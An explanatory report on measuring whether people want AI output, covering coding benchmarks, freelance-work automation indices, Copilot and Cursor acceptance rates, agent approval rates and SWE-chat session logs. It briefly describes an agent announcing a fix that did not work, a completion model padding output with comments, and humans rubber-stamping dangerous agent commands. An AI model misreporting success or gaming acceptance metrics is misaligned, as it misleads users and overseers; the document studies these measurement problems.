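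A rubric's author tests it by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then checking whether a valid but unusual one fails. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81 percent less often than SWE-bench Pro. They do not report how often maintainers would merge an agent's passing patch if shown it. That figure would be the best test of whether a written rubric can replace the maintainer, who may notice problems that nobody thought to write down.

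In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks. It scored 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 tasks (Main) and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50 (Diamond). GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3 percent. The scores combine how often an agent clears every blocker with how much of the weighted criteria it then meets, so they are not merge rates. An agent that clears every blocker in 40 percent of its attempts, and meets 85 percent of the weighted criteria in those attempts, scores 0.40 × 0.85, or 34 percent. The share of patches that pass is therefore at least as high as the score, and usually higher.

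Cognition has since changed the benchmark twice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *FrontierCode 1.1* that version 1.1 scores a run zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks from more projects, with 43 percent more blockers. Its human-approved solutions change 89 percent more lines on average than those in version 1.1. More of the criteria now concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also finds it in a neighbouring one.

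| Model | Version 1.1, Main (percent) | Rank on 1.1 | Version 2.0 (percent) | Rank on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 1 | 45.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 2 | 42.8 | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 3 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 4 | 28.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 5 | 26.3 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 6 | 24.3 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 7 | 17.7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 8 | 19.3 | 7 |

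Scores can be compared fairly only within a column. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell between the two versions because the tasks got harder, not because the model got worse. The rules also changed between Claude Opus 4.8's 34.3 percent in June and Claude Opus 5.5's 54.6 percent, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure progress.

*Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes Cognition's own model with its version 1.1 score on a benchmark that Cognition designed and runs. SWE-2 ranked third of these eight models on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, which is some evidence that Cognition did not build the new version to favor it. Outsiders can't check much further because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop them from leaking into training data. Epoch AI's FrontierCode figures are not independent confirmation, since they come from Cognition's leaderboard.

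### The Remote Labor Index and the reasonable client

Outside software, the person who has to keep the work is often a client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each includes the written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

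An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does.
3. The same as the second verdict, and the agent's work is better overall.

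Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So they asked evaluators for an overall judgement with a written justification. FrontierCode's designers chose rubrics over an overall judgement, which is easier to defend for code because tests can check much of the work.

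The evaluators did not commission the work, so they have to imagine a reasonable client. This keeps their own tastes out of the result but may also leave out what the real client cared about. They also know which version is the professional's, so the comparison is not blind. Because that version is the standard, the index does not measure how often the evaluators would accept a second freelancer's work on the same brief, which would be the equivalent of METR's 68 percent.

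Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but they rejected nearly everything, so agreement would be high even by chance. If each evaluator accepted 5 percent of deliverables at random, any two would agree 90.5 percent of the time. Measured against that baseline, 94.4 percent agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.41.

The best agent in the original study, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies in 14.8 percent. A deliverable could have more than one of these faults. Some faults were glaring, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

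Results have improved quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. News reports from the July 2026 release, such as The Decoder's, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well ahead of the other models.

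The rise from 2.5 percent reflects a change in set-up as well as better models. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent criticised their drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. That budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. This set-up is closer to real freelance work, where people revise before they deliver, but it makes the older and newer figures hard to compare.

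The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It built an agent that opened both versions in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted this judge until its overall acceptance rate for four older models, about 3 percent, matched the human one. They then gave it work from two models that it had not seen before:

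| Model | Accepted by people (percent) | Accepted by the AI judge (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 18.8 |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it made the new ones look two to three times as successful as they were. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the file.

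An automated judge therefore needs to be rechecked against human decisions whenever a new model appears, because newer models may produce work that looks right in ways the judge has not been tested on. The same applies to the FrontierCode criteria that a language model grades.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, which makes it a real client rather than an imagined one. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave models tasks it does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standards it expects of human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which none met the standard for an employee.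 An agent can thus satisfy much of a rubric without producing work that Epoch would accept from its own staff.

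## Acceptance rates for suggestions and edits

Expert review takes hours, whereas a code editor can log millions of decisions as people work. GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants, began by offering completions. When a programmer paused, it displayed some grey text at the cursor. The programmer pressed Tab to accept the text or kept typing to reject it. The basic measure is

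acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown.

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou et al., 2022) also reports events logged before and after that decision. The averages below cover four weeks of use by 2,047 people.

| Stage | Average per person | Share of an earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moments when a completion might have fitted | 13,085 | |
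| Completions shown | 1,872 | 14 percent of those moments |
| Completions accepted | 504 | 27 percent of those shown |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 76 percent of those accepted |
| Exactly unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48 percent of those accepted |

"Mostly unchanged" means that the programmer's edits, counted in single characters, come to less than 33 percent.

The persistence rate is the share of accepted completions that are still in the code after a set time. Counting only exact matches, 241 completions remained after 10 minutes. They made up 48 percent of the completions accepted but 13 percent of those shown, so a study has to state which total it uses. Researchers can also count characters instead of suggestions, which gives a whole function more weight than a closing bracket.

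### Acceptance and perceived productivity

In early 2022, GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using Copilot's free preview for their everyday programming. Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. The respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged each person's ratings into a score for perceived productivity, then correlated the scores with usage measures from the logs.

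| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, per completion shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, per completion shown | 0.22 |
| Accepted, per hour of use | 0.21 |
| Exactly unchanged after 10 minutes, per completion shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted, per hour of use | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, per completion accepted | 0.04 |
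| Exactly unchanged after 10 minutes, per completion accepted | 0.00 |

The result surprised the researchers, who had reasoned that accepting a completion and then having to delete it wastes the programmer's time. Their explanation is that a rough suggestion that serves as a template can be more useful than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. A persistence measure counts a rewritten template as a failure even if the programmer was glad to have it.

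Acceptance rate was only slightly more closely related to the scores than the second measure in the table. But that measure is the acceptance rate multiplied by a persistence rate, and persistence alone had almost no relation to the scores.

A correlation of 0.24 is weak, since it accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in people's scores. Perceived productivity also differs from actual speed and from whether people wanted the code. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80 percent of suggestions by accident would probably be no more productive as a result.

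Acceptance also varies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. Programmers in the United States accepted 21.2 percent of completions during typical working hours and 23.5 percent on weekends. The time of day mattered little, but people accepted more when they worked at their usual times. Rates were higher for Python and JavaScript than for TypeScript, so a team's acceptance rate could change when it switched languages, even if the assistant stayed the same.

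### Accepting first and checking afterwards

Pressing Tab doesn't always mean that the programmer has judged the code. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working for up to about 20 minutes on an assigned task with Copilot. Straight afterwards, the participants watched the recording and labelled each short segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion.

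Copilot showed participants 1,024 suggestions, and they accepted 34 percent. Individual acceptance rates ranged from 14 to 61 percent. Participants spent more time verifying suggestions than on any other activity, at 22.4 percent of the average session. Activities that exist only because of Copilot took up 51.5 percent of the session in total.

One of the 12 labels was for accepting a suggestion intending to check it later. Some participants did this to see the code in colour, since the editor shows suggestions in grey and highlights code only once it is accepted. Others did it because Copilot was offering a longer piece of code line by line. In one session, a suggested line called a function named `cost` that did not exist yet. Copilot offered the function only after the programmer had accepted the line, so the programmer couldn't have judged the line before accepting it.

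When participants put off checking in this way, they accepted 98 percent of suggestions. They later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they had accepted unchecked, compared with 18 percent of those they had checked first. For suggestions they put off checking, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds on verification before acceptance, or 15.21 seconds when later checking was included. A log that ends at acceptance would therefore leave out most of the verification time for these suggestions.

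Mozannar and colleagues conclude that this habit inflates acceptance rates, and recommend measuring the share of accepted suggestions that survive for a period such as 10 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues addressed a different question, finding that acceptance was the better guide to how productive people felt. Survival is closer to measuring whether people chose to keep the code, although it misses useful templates. The study by Mozannar and colleagues was small, and 11 participants had never used Copilot before, so the percentages may not hold for experienced users.

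### Counting the text that stays

Acceptance rates also depend on how a tool divides its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues warned that cutting each suggestion in half would raise the rate without helping anyone. Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If the tool offers the same code in halves, they accept 30 first halves and then the 30 second halves that follow. They reject the other 70 first halves, so the tool never shows the second halves of those suggestions. The acceptance rate rises from 30 percent to 46 percent (60 of 130), even though the programmers accept the same code.

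GitHub later reported a related problem with Copilot in *The road to better completions* (October 2025). The company had originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, but came to see that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to optimise as well for accepted and retained characters, meaning those that programmers accept and leave in place. GitHub's new completion model raised this measure by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent.

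The two measures can also point in opposite directions. Suppose a company tests two designs over the same amount of programming:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 60 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Characters per accepted suggestion | 60 | 25 |
| Characters accepted | 1,800 | 600 |
| Share of those characters retained | 70 percent | 90 percent |
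| Characters retained | 1,260 | 540 |

Design B has higher acceptance and retention rates but leaves less than half as much text in the program. Both rates are proportions, so they don't depend on how much code the programmer received.

Programmers still may not prefer design A. It interrupted them with 70 suggestions they didn't take, against 36 for design B, and they had to remove 540 characters they had already accepted, against 60. Longer text isn't necessarily more useful either, as an early version of GitHub's new model learned to pad its completions with comments. A company choosing between the designs needs the counts as well as the rates, and it has to decide how many unwanted interruptions a useful suggestion is worth.

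### Choosing when to stay silent

A tool can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose it generates 100 suggestions in a session, 50 with a 60 percent chance of acceptance and 50 with a 10 percent chance. If it shows all 100, the programmer accepts about 35. If it shows only the first 50, the programmer accepts about 30, and the rate rises from 35 to 60 percent although no suggestion has improved.

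Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a completion model called Tab that handles over 400 million requests a day and must decide each time whether to make a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the company's approach with a simplified rule: suggest only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. It also cites a 2022 analysis that found a similar filter in Copilot, with a cutoff of 15 percent. Two products with different cutoffs would have different acceptance rates even if they ran the same model.

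Cursor's new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to reject. If the old acceptance rate was 30 percent, for example, rejections fell by about 30 percent.

The acceptance rate works best for comparing two versions of the same tool. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users or requests to the current version or a new one, so differences in programming language, working hours and personal habits balance out between the groups. The same software also counts the acceptances in both groups. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing small changes to a model, but not for changes in how the tool operates.

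GitHub has published A/B test results for a Copilot feature that suggests edits to existing code, including edits some lines away from the cursor. The tests compared each 2025 release with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes, treating both as relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which users hid suggestions | Implied number accepted |
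|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The November release raised the acceptance rate the most and the April release the least, but only the April release increased the number of suggestions users accepted. The later releases mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected or hidden. GitHub reduced the number of suggestions in May after developers complained that there were too many, though other developers wanted them more often.

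### Choosing between two completions

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the same name for the code editor VS Code. The extension shows one programmer two completions at once, whereas an A/B test compares different people, or the same people at different moments. The completions come from two different models and appear one above the other in random order. The programmer presses Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or keeps typing to take neither. The extension waits until both are ready, so the faster model gains no advantage by appearing first.

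Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. To turn the votes into a ranking, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength β and assumes that

probability that i beats j = e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

A difference of 0.4 in strength, for instance, means that programmers pick the stronger model's completion about 60 percent of the time.

The resulting ranking had almost no relation to rankings from three fixed benchmarks, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. It agreed better with the coding ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in a chat window, with a correlation of 0.62. These correlations are rough because they cover at most ten models, but they suggest that programmers at work choose for reasons that benchmark scores don't measure. The kind of task affected the results far more than the programming language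 did. Between algorithm problems and interface and server code, 31 percent of the head-to-head results changed substantially, compared with 7 percent between Python and other languages.

Both completions are offered for the same need at the same moment, so a programmer's general readiness to press Tab doesn't favour either model. But a vote shows only which completion the programmer preferred, and the ranking leaves out cases where the programmer took neither. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about 390 for every vote. People were less likely to accept anything when completions arrived slowly, which explains some of the missing votes. Chi and colleagues left measurement of how much of the chosen code persisted to future work.

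### Approving an agent's work

With a completion, a person sees a short piece of text and decides whether to add it, but an agent may edit a dozen files before anyone looks at the changes. GitHub documents that Copilot's agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow and often edits files without explicit acceptance, so its edits don't count as suggested lines.

Lines written by an agent count as added but not as suggested, so the ratio of lines added to lines suggested can exceed 100 percent. Suppose Copilot suggests 200 lines as completions, the programmer accepts 60, and an agent writes another 900. The ratio is then 960 ÷ 200, or 480 percent. GitHub's *Track Copilot code generation metrics in a dashboard* (2025) introduced separate figures for changes that users start and changes that agents make, which avoids this problem.

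Even when people click to accept, the acceptance rate depends on how the tool counts outputs and acceptances. When one request to Copilot produces several blocks of code, GitHub counts each block as a separate output but each click to accept as a single acceptance. Pressing the Copy button counts as an acceptance, but copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not. GitHub also changes how it logs activity. According to its *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), Copilot's command-line tool always reported zero suggested lines until July 2026, and its logs could count one edit twice. A company comparing figures from before and after the update could mistake the new logging for a change in behaviour. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* nevertheless tells managers that a high acceptance rate for completions indicates relevant and useful suggestions.

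Agents' edits also vary widely in size. If a programmer accepts nine one-line edits and rejects one of 400 lines, the acceptance rate is 90 percent by edits and about 2 percent by lines. If the programmer instead accepts the 400-line edit to get five useful lines, both rates are 100 percent.

Accepting an edit can also take much less time than reading it. In the invented case of the crashing date field, reading the agent's 400-line fix might take half an hour, while accepting it takes one click and the project's history makes it easy to undo. A programmer may therefore reasonably accept the edit just to try it out. The click then records a decision to examine the code further, made before the programmer has decided whether to keep it.

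Many agents also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes approving such actions from reviewing the code, because an action's effects may never appear in the code. A user may let an agent run the tests and still dislike the code it wrote. Approval rates for actions are therefore poor evidence of whether users wanted the output, even when they consider each request carefully.

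Users often approve an agent's requests without checking them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. But the decline during sessions fits the explanation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that repeated approval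 may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

In a growing share of sessions, no person approves individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off, and since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automated check by default. An approval in the log may therefore be a person's decision, a standing rule they set months ago, or the output of another model. Researchers should separate these three kinds before calculating a rate, and leave out approvals that no person gave.

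Users are much choosier about plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan is usually shorter than the code it leads to, and rejecting it avoids having to undo the work later. The acceptance rate for plans is therefore more informative than the one for permission requests, though it covers only the proposed work, not the result.

Users who turn on automatic approval may still be paying attention. New users turn it on for about 20 percent of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users turn it on more often, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that they also interrupt the agent more often. An acceptance rate doesn't record this shift from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

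## Work that users discard or push back on during a session

A project's history contains only the code that someone committed. If an agent writes 400 lines and the user deletes 395 of them before committing, the history shows only a five-line change. A session log records the user's messages, the agent's replies, every file the agent edited, and every command it ran. Researchers can compare the log with the commit to see what the user discarded, and read the messages to see what the user objected to.

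*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the first large public collection of such logs. The sessions come from public GitHub projects whose developers installed a logging tool made by Entire.io and chose to publish what it recorded. The first release, in April 2026, had 5,851 sessions, about 85 percent of them from Claude Code. The September release has almost 18,000. The developers are early adopters working on public projects, so their habits may differ from those of programmers inside companies.

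### Tracing lines from the agent to the commit

To find out what happened to an agent's code, the researchers replay its edits in order. After each edit, they compare the file with its previous version and tag every new line as the agent's. They then check which tagged lines appear in the commit. In the September release, 1,000 lines written by an agent end up as follows:

- 594 reach the commit.
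- 81 disappear because the agent overwrites its own work.
- 298 disappear because the user deletes them.
- 27 disappear because the user overwrites them.

Baumann and colleagues define two ratios from these counts. Coding efficiency covers everything the agent wrote:

coding efficiency = agent lines committed ÷ all lines the agent wrote = 594 ÷ 1,000 = 59.4 percent.

The code survival rate covers only the lines that remained after the agent's own rewriting:

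code survival rate = agent lines committed ÷ agent lines in its final version = 594 ÷ 919 ≈ 65 percent.

Survival here stops at the commit, and says nothing about how long the code lasts after a merge.

The ratios can differ sharply depending on who removes the unwanted code. In the invented case of the crashing date field, suppose the maintainer cuts the agent's 400 lines to five by hand. Both ratios are 1.25 percent. If the maintainer instead tells the agent to cut them, efficiency is still 1.25 percent but survival is 100 percent. Baumann and colleagues report that agents typically overwrite their own code after the user has pushed back, so this difference matters in practice. Efficiency reflects that unwanted work, but it also falls when an agent improves a rough draft before the user has seen it.

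Baumann and colleagues calculate the rates from counts for each commit, using only sessions whose lines they could match clearly to commits (48.6 percent of sessions in the April release). The published figures appear to be averages of many separate rates. In the April release, 44.3 percent of agent lines reached the commit and agents overwrote 9.3 percent. Pooling all the lines and excluding those that agents overwrote would give a survival rate of 48.8 percent (44.3 ÷ 90.7), but the reported rate is 50.3 percent.

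The difference is small there, but it could be large in a study where session sizes vary a lot. If a user keeps all 10 lines from one session and 100 of 1,000 lines from another, the average of the two rates is 55 percent, although the user kept only 11 percent of the code. A study should report both the average, which describes the typical session, and the pooled rate, which describes the typical line.

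### What discarded code can mean

People sometimes ask for code they don't intend to keep, such as two versions of a page to choose between or a short script to find the cause of a bug. The code they discard was still useful. Line matching also counts an agent's original lines as deleted when the user moves a function to another file or restructures it. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how useful the agent was. The survey of Copilot users similarly found that people valued rough completions they went on to rewrite.

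A high survival rate is just as hard to interpret. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed lines. In the April release, users committed 59.0 percent of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 38.2 percent in sessions where person and agent both contributed code. The agents may have produced better-targeted code for people who delegated heavily, or those people may have checked it less.

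Some other results fit the second explanation. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security weaknesses, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.76 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.14 for shared work and 0.08 for code written entirely by people. A single pattern in JavaScript code accounted for most of the weaknesses, so the kind of project may explain part of the difference. Users pushed back about equally often in all these groups, so heavy delegators were not simply accepting everything. They may have been judging the running program without reading the code, which makes security weaknesses hard to notice.

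Some of the gap comes from how sessions are grouped. A session counts as vibe coding only if its commit contains almost no human-written lines, so a session in which the user replaced much of the agent's code by hand falls into the shared group. Sessions whose commits contain no agent lines, 22.7 percent of the April release, are left out of both ratios. In many of these, the agent probably just answered questions or handled version control, but they would also include any session in which the user discarded all the agent's code and rewrote it by hand. Leaving out those sessions makes both ratios too high.

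### Failure reports, corrections and rejections

Session logs also contain users' feedback on the agent's work. In the September release, users pushed back after 45.7 percent of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response. Users either pushed back on or interrupted 50.2 percent of turns.

The labelling guide distinguishes three kinds of pushback:

- **Failure reports** tell the agent that its output doesn't work. In one session, the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.
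- **Corrections** give missing information or a new direction. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
- **Rejections** refuse or undo the work without giving a specific correction. The guide describes such output as "unwanted even if functional".

Of the three, rejections come closest to measuring unwanted output, whereas a failure report describes a problem that a good test might have caught. Corrections are a mixed measure because the guide includes messages such as "actually, let's do X instead", which may mean only that the user had a new idea after seeing the result.

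Baumann and colleagues report one combined rate, so the 45.7 percent could consist mostly of failure reports or mostly of rejections. Researchers can count the two separately in the data. SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*, which documents the first release, lists a pushback label for each user message. These labels are more detailed than the paper's, with separate ones for changed requirements, complaints about the agent's pace, and users taking over the work.

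A user's rejection may concern how the agent worked rather than what it produced. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a session in which the user asked for a small change to a command-line tool. When the agent began to edit the code, the user refused the edit and told it to create a new branch first (a separate line of development for the change). The user still wanted the change, and later asked the agent to extend it.

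The dataset's pushback labels are less reliable than the agreement between human labellers suggests. For the April release, two people labelled 90 messages and agreed on whether the user was pushing back in 94.4 percent of them (a kappa of 0.89). A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then labelled the full dataset. Measured against 100 human labels, it correctly judged whether the user was pushing back 79 percent of the time and chose the exact category 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 83 and 74 percent, but the researchers chose the cheaper model because each label required reading the whole session up to that point.

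Errors on this scale can shift the headline rate. If the model mislabels 21 percent of messages of both kinds, a true pushback rate of 31 percent comes out as 39 percent, the figure for the April release. The real error rates may differ between the two kinds. The instructions favour the pushback label in unclear cases where the message contains words such as "wrong" or "undo", which could raise the rate further. A study that counts rejections separately should have people check a sample of them, because false labels can easily outnumber true ones in a rare category.

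Pushback is also a normal part of some work. In the April release, users pushed back on 75 percent of requests about the visible parts of websites and apps, roughly twice the overall rate. People often can't say exactly how a page should look until they see a version of it. Most sessions also involved what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", a user with a stable goal who asks for precise adjustments. Ten small corrections in such a session may bring the work closer to what the user wants, even though they count as more pushback than a single "undo that" that may discard all of it. Pushback rates are therefore most useful for comparing agents on similar tasks with similar users.

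### Keeping more code while objecting more often

Between the two releases of SWE-chat, users kept a larger share of the agents' code but also pushed back more often.

| Measure | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,851 | almost 18,000 |
| Coding efficiency (percent) | 44.3 | 59.4 |
| Code survival rate (percent) | 50.3 | about 65 |
| Turns followed by pushback (percent) | 39 | 45.7 |
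| Turns with pushback or an interruption (percent) | 44 | 50.2 |

If both signals measured how much users wanted the output, they should have moved in opposite directions. One explanation is that efficiency is measured in lines of code and pushback in messages. A user can object to a button's colour five times and still commit nearly all the code.

The mix of users probably changed as well. Vibe coding doubled from about 20 to over 40 percent of sessions during the three months covered by the April release, and users keep more code in such sessions. But that can't explain the whole rise in efficiency. If every session in the September release had been vibe coding, efficiency at the April rate for that group would have been 59.0 percent, slightly below the reported 59.4. Users must have kept more code within at least one group, unless the method of calculation changed. The agents may have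 improved, or people may have become less strict, but it's impossible to tell which from the log alone.

### Interruptions and experience

Interruptions are easier to record than pushback because the user presses a key to stop the agent, so no labeller has to interpret a message. But the meaning of an interruption changes as people learn to use the tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with around 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without any approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20 percent to more than 40 percent.

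Anthropic attributes both trends to users shifting from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. A company's interruption rate could therefore nearly double as its programmers gain experience, even if the agent's work stayed the same. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would raise the rate too.

The interruption rate can also fall because the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A study that compares interruption rates needs to group users by experience and approval settings, or follow the same people over time.

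The reasons for interrupting vary too. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

| Reason for interrupting | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7 |
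| The requirements had changed | 5 |

At least 14 percent of the interruptions came from users who were ready to carry on themselves and may have been quite satisfied. Many other interruptions happen before there is any output to judge. In the April release of SWE-chat, 32 percent of interrupted turns stopped just as the agent moved from planning to carrying out its plan.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. SWE-chat found the opposite in its Claude Code sessions, where the agent asked in only 1.4 percent of turns and users interrupted several times as often. So an interruption rate from one group of users is a poor benchmark for another, even when both use the same product.

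### Replaying sessions with a simulated user

If pushback shows what a person wants, it should help predict how that person would react to a different agent. Kim and colleagues explored this by building simulated users from 89 recorded sessions. A language model reads each session and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. When a new agent attempts the same task, the simulator checks the agent's actions against this list and writes the user's next message. For example, the simulated user based on the command-line tool session objects only if the new agent gives it a reason to.

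The researchers ran each session with two versions of an agent. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had pushed back on, and the other to avoid them. They scored both on how much of the work they completed and how many messages they required:

score = share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) ÷ (messages from the simulated user + 1).

The message counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent seven further messages, an agent that meets 80 percent of the goals with seven messages scores 0.8 × 8/8, or 80 percent. One that meets the same goals with three messages scores 0.8 × 8/4, or 160 percent.

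The agent that avoided the unwelcome actions won in 52 sessions and lost in 23, a win rate of 66.3 percent when ties count as half a win. With three other designs of simulated user, its win rate was between 50.6 and 55.6 percent, not clearly better than chance.

This is some evidence that recorded objections carry over to agents the user never worked with. But Kim and colleagues built the simulated users from the same sessions that contained the objections, so the result mainly shows that the simulator applies them consistently, and real people might have reacted differently. When the simulator wrote the real user's next message, its versions scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity in content and style. In 52.2 percent of its replays, it asked for extra work that the real user had not requested. In a separate study, 16 people read replies from simulated versions of themselves and marked 49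 percent as sounding like them, 38 percent as partly so and 13 percent as unlike them. Simulated pushback can help compare agents cheaply, but it can't yet replace pushback from real users.

### Abandoned sessions and unvoiced complaints

Kim and colleagues also assume that users accept anything they don't object to. All session studies face this problem, because some users give up or tolerate poor work without saying so.

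SWE-chat omits sessions in which a dissatisfied user abandoned the agent's work and committed nothing, because the logging tool publishes a session only together with a commit. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much these sessions could lower the average success score, a language model's rating of each session from 0 to 100. The average in the September release is 73.2. If 30 percent of all sessions were missing for this reason, and each deserved a zero, the average across all sessions would be 0.70 × 73.2, or 51.2.

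If 30 percent of sessions were abandoned, and they produced as much code per session as the others but users kept none of it, efficiency would fall from 59.4 to about 42 percent. Nobody knows the real share of abandoned sessions, but a company that records sessions on its own servers could measure it, because its logs include sessions that never led to a commit.

Other users stay in the session but don't complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged that something had gone wrong in 62,557 of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79 percent of these cases, a clear sign in 12 percent, and a mixed response in 9 percent.

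The 79 percent share of failures without a complaint is too high for a comparison with agent sessions, because in 63 percent of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no later one in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share was 50 percent. At that rate, counting complaints would still miss half of the failures.

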